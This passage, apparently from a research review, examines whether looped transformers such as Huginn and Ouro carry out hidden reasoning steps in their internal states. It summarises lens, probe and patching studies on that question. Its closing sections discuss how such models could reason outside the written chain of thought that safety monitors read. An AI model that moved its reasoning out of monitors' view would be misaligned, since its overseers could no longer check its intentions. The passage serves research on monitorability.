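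| 1 | (5, 0) | (5, 28) |
| 2 | (5, 20) | (5, 20) |
| 3 | (5, 20) | (5, 20) |

Both runs end at (5, 20), although one gave the wrong answer, 28, on the way. An observer who sees only the end state can't tell which run produced it. Someone who knows the input and the rule learns nothing more from the end state, because the input and the rule determine it.

The end state can still contain more than the answer. It contains the intermediate result 5 because that also depends only on the input. Path independence excludes a record of what happened in a particular run, such as a wrong turn or an abandoned guess. Finding the 5 doesn't prove that the model used it. If the state had a third number that also became a + b but affected nothing else, a probe would read it just as easily.

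Huginn's memory of earlier iterations is short. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* describes a test that cut off the recalled input from iteration 8 onwards. The median rank that the lens gave the answer among all tokens fell from 11 to 2,749 within one iteration, then to chance level. Reducing the recalled input to a quarter of its strength for only the last four of 16 iterations changed the model's next token on all eight prompts. So when content seems to persist in Huginn's state, the block is repeatedly recomputing it from the input.

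In *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II*, Huang and colleagues use this property to save computation. They trained a small network to predict a prompt's end state directly, then ran one ordinary iteration. This method processed long prompts up to 1.79 times as fast but lowered average benchmark scores by 1.0 to 4.5 points. So a model can reach roughly the same end state without most of the usual iterations. They also keep only the last iteration's keys and values, which discards much of the evidence an observer would need to reconstruct how the model reached that state.

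### Looking for hidden steps in Huginn

To find any reasoning steps, researchers have to look in the intermediate states. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) looked for them by giving Huginn 2,000 short arithmetic problems such as (9 + 8) * 2. The prompt instructed the model to answer immediately, without writing any steps, and included four examples of this. With 16 iterations, the model got 19% of the problems right.

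They decoded the states in two ways. The *logit lens* normalizes a state and then applies the matrix that the model uses to turn its final state into a score for every token. The *coda lens* first passes the state through the coda, Huginn's two output layers, and then applies the same two steps.

The two decoders gave very different outputs, and the difference depended on which of the block's four layers had produced the state. After the fourth layer, the logit lens gave unrelated words such as "friendships" and "impulse", while the coda lens gave almost only numbers. After the first layer, the logit lens mostly gave numbers, while the coda lens gave general words such as "answer" and "clarification". Lu and colleagues suggest that the fourth layer differs because its output goes to the coda as well as to the next iteration.

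This problem remains after the model settles, because each layer settles at its own state. A decoder that works on one layer can therefore fail on another at every iteration. The decoded ranks did rise and fall with the same period as the block.

To test whether Huginn calculates in steps, Lu and colleagues selected 67 problems that it had solved and whose intermediate and final results were different single digits. In 2*3+1, for example, the intermediate result is 6 and the final result is 7. If the model calculated in steps, 6 should rise in the ranking before 7. In the early iterations, the intermediate and final results both rose quickly, and the final result generally ranked higher. Around the sixth iteration, the intermediate result moved ahead in most examples. This might mean that the model was revising its answer, but Lu and colleagues leave this open.

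Extra iterations did not replace written reasoning for Huginn on GSM8K. When the model couldn't write its steps down, its accuracy rose only from 3.1% with 4 iterations to 4.9% with 32, and was no higher with 256. With written reasoning and 64 iterations, its accuracy was 24.9% under the same strict scoring.

The decoding results are weaker evidence. Both lenses can find a number only if the state represents it in nearly the same form as an output token, and a model may be able to answer such short problems without a separate intermediate step. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that hidden reasoning could be too subtle or too spread out for their tools to detect.

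### Present, computed or used

A probe can fail to detect a value even when the state certainly contains it. Shalev Merin (2026), in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, made sets of word problems that differed in a single digit and examined the state at the last token of the prompt. In Ouro-1.4B, a probe that compared the variants of each problem identified the digit with 92% to 97% accuracy. A standard probe, which sees one prompt at a time, was 15% to 23% accurate, where chance is 10%. Training it on more than 5,000 questions raised its accuracy to 36%.

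A successful probe can also be misleading. Every token that Shalev Merin varied left a trace at the same position, including a colour word in an irrelevant sentence, so a probe that seems to detect a sum may instead be detecting the two numbers being added.

To separate these possibilities, Shalev Merin gave Ouro-1.4B pairs of problems, a + b − c and a − b − c, whose wording differed only in the first operation. After removing what the inputs and the answer could explain, Shalev Merin tested whether the model's state followed the intermediate result, a + b or a − b. It did just before the last digit of the answer, but the signal made up less than 1% of the remaining variation. The signal could also have come from the answer with c added back, which has the same last digit as the intermediate result.

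Replacing the part of the state that represented a + b with the corresponding part from another problem changed the answer in about 4% of pairs, compared with 0.3% for a random replacement. Replacing the part that represented the answer changed the answer in 91% of pairs. So Ouro may contain an intermediate result that it doesn't write out, which goes somewhat beyond what Lu and colleagues found in Huginn. It is still unclear whether the model uses that result at that point.

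An experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, an ordinary transformer, shows that a value can be readable at a token where the model doesn't use it. The model had to name the capital of the country containing a given city, without naming the country. From the middle layers on, a simple classifier could read the country at the last token of the prompt with at least 92% accuracy, but replacing the entire state there had no effect on the answer until late in the network. The country was also readable at the city's own token, where replacing only the part of the state that represented it changed the answer in 79% of pairs.

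### Models that visibly work in steps

The clearest examples of hidden steps come from small models trained on a task with intermediate steps. In *Inside the Loop*, Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026) gave looped transformers the links of a 16-node cycle in shuffled order and asked which node lay a given number of steps from the start. The models were never shown during training which nodes lay in between.

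In most of the networks examined, probes could read these nodes one after another as the iterations advanced. A network with eight iterations covered eight steps, about one per iteration, while one with four iterations covered several steps in each. A 32-layer transformer with separate weights for each layer could solve the task when trained at a lower learning rate, but probes could read almost nothing about the path before layer 25.

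Sesodia and colleagues also tested whether the looped networks used these states. Partway through a run, they replaced the network's state with one from a run that had started at a different node of the same cycle. The network then completed the other walk and gave that walk's answer. In two of the three networks, this worked in every case from the second iteration onwards, and in the third network, from the sixth iteration.

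Here, too, earlier parts of the route faded from the state as the computation continued. Probes could read a node for only about two more iterations after the walk had moved past it, so an observer who looked only at the last state would find the destination and perhaps the last few nodes.

Sesodia and colleagues offer two reasons why Lu and colleagues found so little. The first is the decoder. The logit lens revealed every step in only one network for each number of iterations, whereas trained probes revealed the steps in most networks. The second is Huginn's training. The number of iterations varied from batch to batch, so Huginn couldn't spread its steps over a fixed schedule, and ordinary text rarely has one correct intermediate result at each step.

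The networks in *Inside the Loop* have no recall, receive the iteration number as an extra input, and ran for a fixed number of iterations in training. Models with a fixed training depth and no recall often overthink, and Sesodia and colleagues did not run theirs for longer than in training. The most legible steps so far therefore come from models that may be unstable, and no experiment has varied stability alone to measure its effect on legibility. Even these networks do not always have readable steps. One reached the right node although six of the seven nodes in between never became readable.

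In larger models, the Jacobian lens has detected steps the model didn't write out on a few riddles. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* uses a prompt about the currency of "the country shaped like a boot". At Ouro's first iteration, the lens gave words such as "boots" and "footwear", and at the second it gave "Italy", which the prompt never mentions. Asked what currency the boot-shaped country used before 2002, Ouro correctly answered the lira, while Huginn answered the euro and its states showed almost no trace of Italy. Huginn's wrong answer is consistent with the missing step, but these are single examples.

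Other designs feed a hidden state back into the model in place of a written token, and causal tests on them have given mixed results. *Not All Thinking is Created Equal* (2026) transplanted such states between multi-step problems, which redirected the answer in a clear step-by-step pattern in only one of the designs tested. *Demystifying Hidden-State Recurrence* (2026) replaced the hidden states on problems the model had solved with their help. Random vectors of the same magnitude lowered the score by only 9.5 points, while zeros lowered it by 67. That model needed vectors of about the right magnitude, but their particular contents mattered much less, so decoding them would reveal little about how it reached its answers.

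### Monitoring reasoning that is not written down

These questions matter for safety because many safety researchers rely on reading a model's written chain of thought. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) explain why this can work in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. In an ordinary transformer, information flows from earlier layers to later ones, and a late result can return to an early layer only if the model writes it down as a token. Long reasoning must therefore pass through text, which a monitor can check for signs of intended misbehaviour. They add that this text may be incomplete, and that any model can do short reasoning without writing it down.

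A loop gives information another path back, from the end of the recurrent block to its beginning. Korbak and colleagues cite the Huginn paper as an example and warn that such models "might not need to verbalize any of their thoughts". They recommend that developers consider monitorability when choosing an architecture and publicly record the decision if they deploy a model without a readable chain of thought. They also ask whether hybrid designs could keep part of the reasoning visible. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) considers preserving this kind of oversight either by protecting readable reasoning during training or by training a second model to translate hidden reasoning into text.

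*Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (2026) supports the concern with a theoretical construction in which each written token summarizes L steps of computation and the steps in between stay in the latent state. With L = 10, a 1,000-step calculation would leave 100 tokens to read. The construction also suggests a compromise in which selected states are trained to be readable and the rest stay hidden. Ouro already does something similar by training on every iteration's prediction, but this makes only the predictions readable, not the reasons for them.

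Test results on existing models are less alarming than the theory. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang, 2026) found no evidence that looped models' written reasoning is systematically harder to monitor than comparable ordinary models', although extra iterations made it less revealing on some tasks. For models that reason in hidden states instead of text, *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) concluded that how much monitorability is lost depends on the task and the monitor. Training monitors on hidden reasoning translated into words recovered the loss on mathematics but not on question answering.

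Hidden states may also provide little information beyond the visible text. Kirin trained a probe on Ouro's hidden states from the first 48 tokens of its reasoning, before the model had stated an answer, to predict whether the eventual answer would be right. Given one right and one wrong answer to the same logic question, the probe scored the right one higher 74% of the time. A language model trained to make the same prediction from the visible text did about as well.

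*Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (Dilgren and Wiegreffe, 2026) gives the most optimistic answer, based on models that reason in hidden vectors between tokens. When the models needed these vectors and answered correctly, the researchers could decode the expected reasoning steps in up to 65% to 93% of cases, depending on the setting. On logic problems, however, the models could almost always give the same answer without the vectors, so there was often no hidden reasoning to find. A version of the method that doesn't need to know the expected steps in advance found a verified line of reasoning for most correct answers but only a minority of wrong ones. Failing to find one can therefore signal that an answer is wrong, but the error usually remains unexplained.
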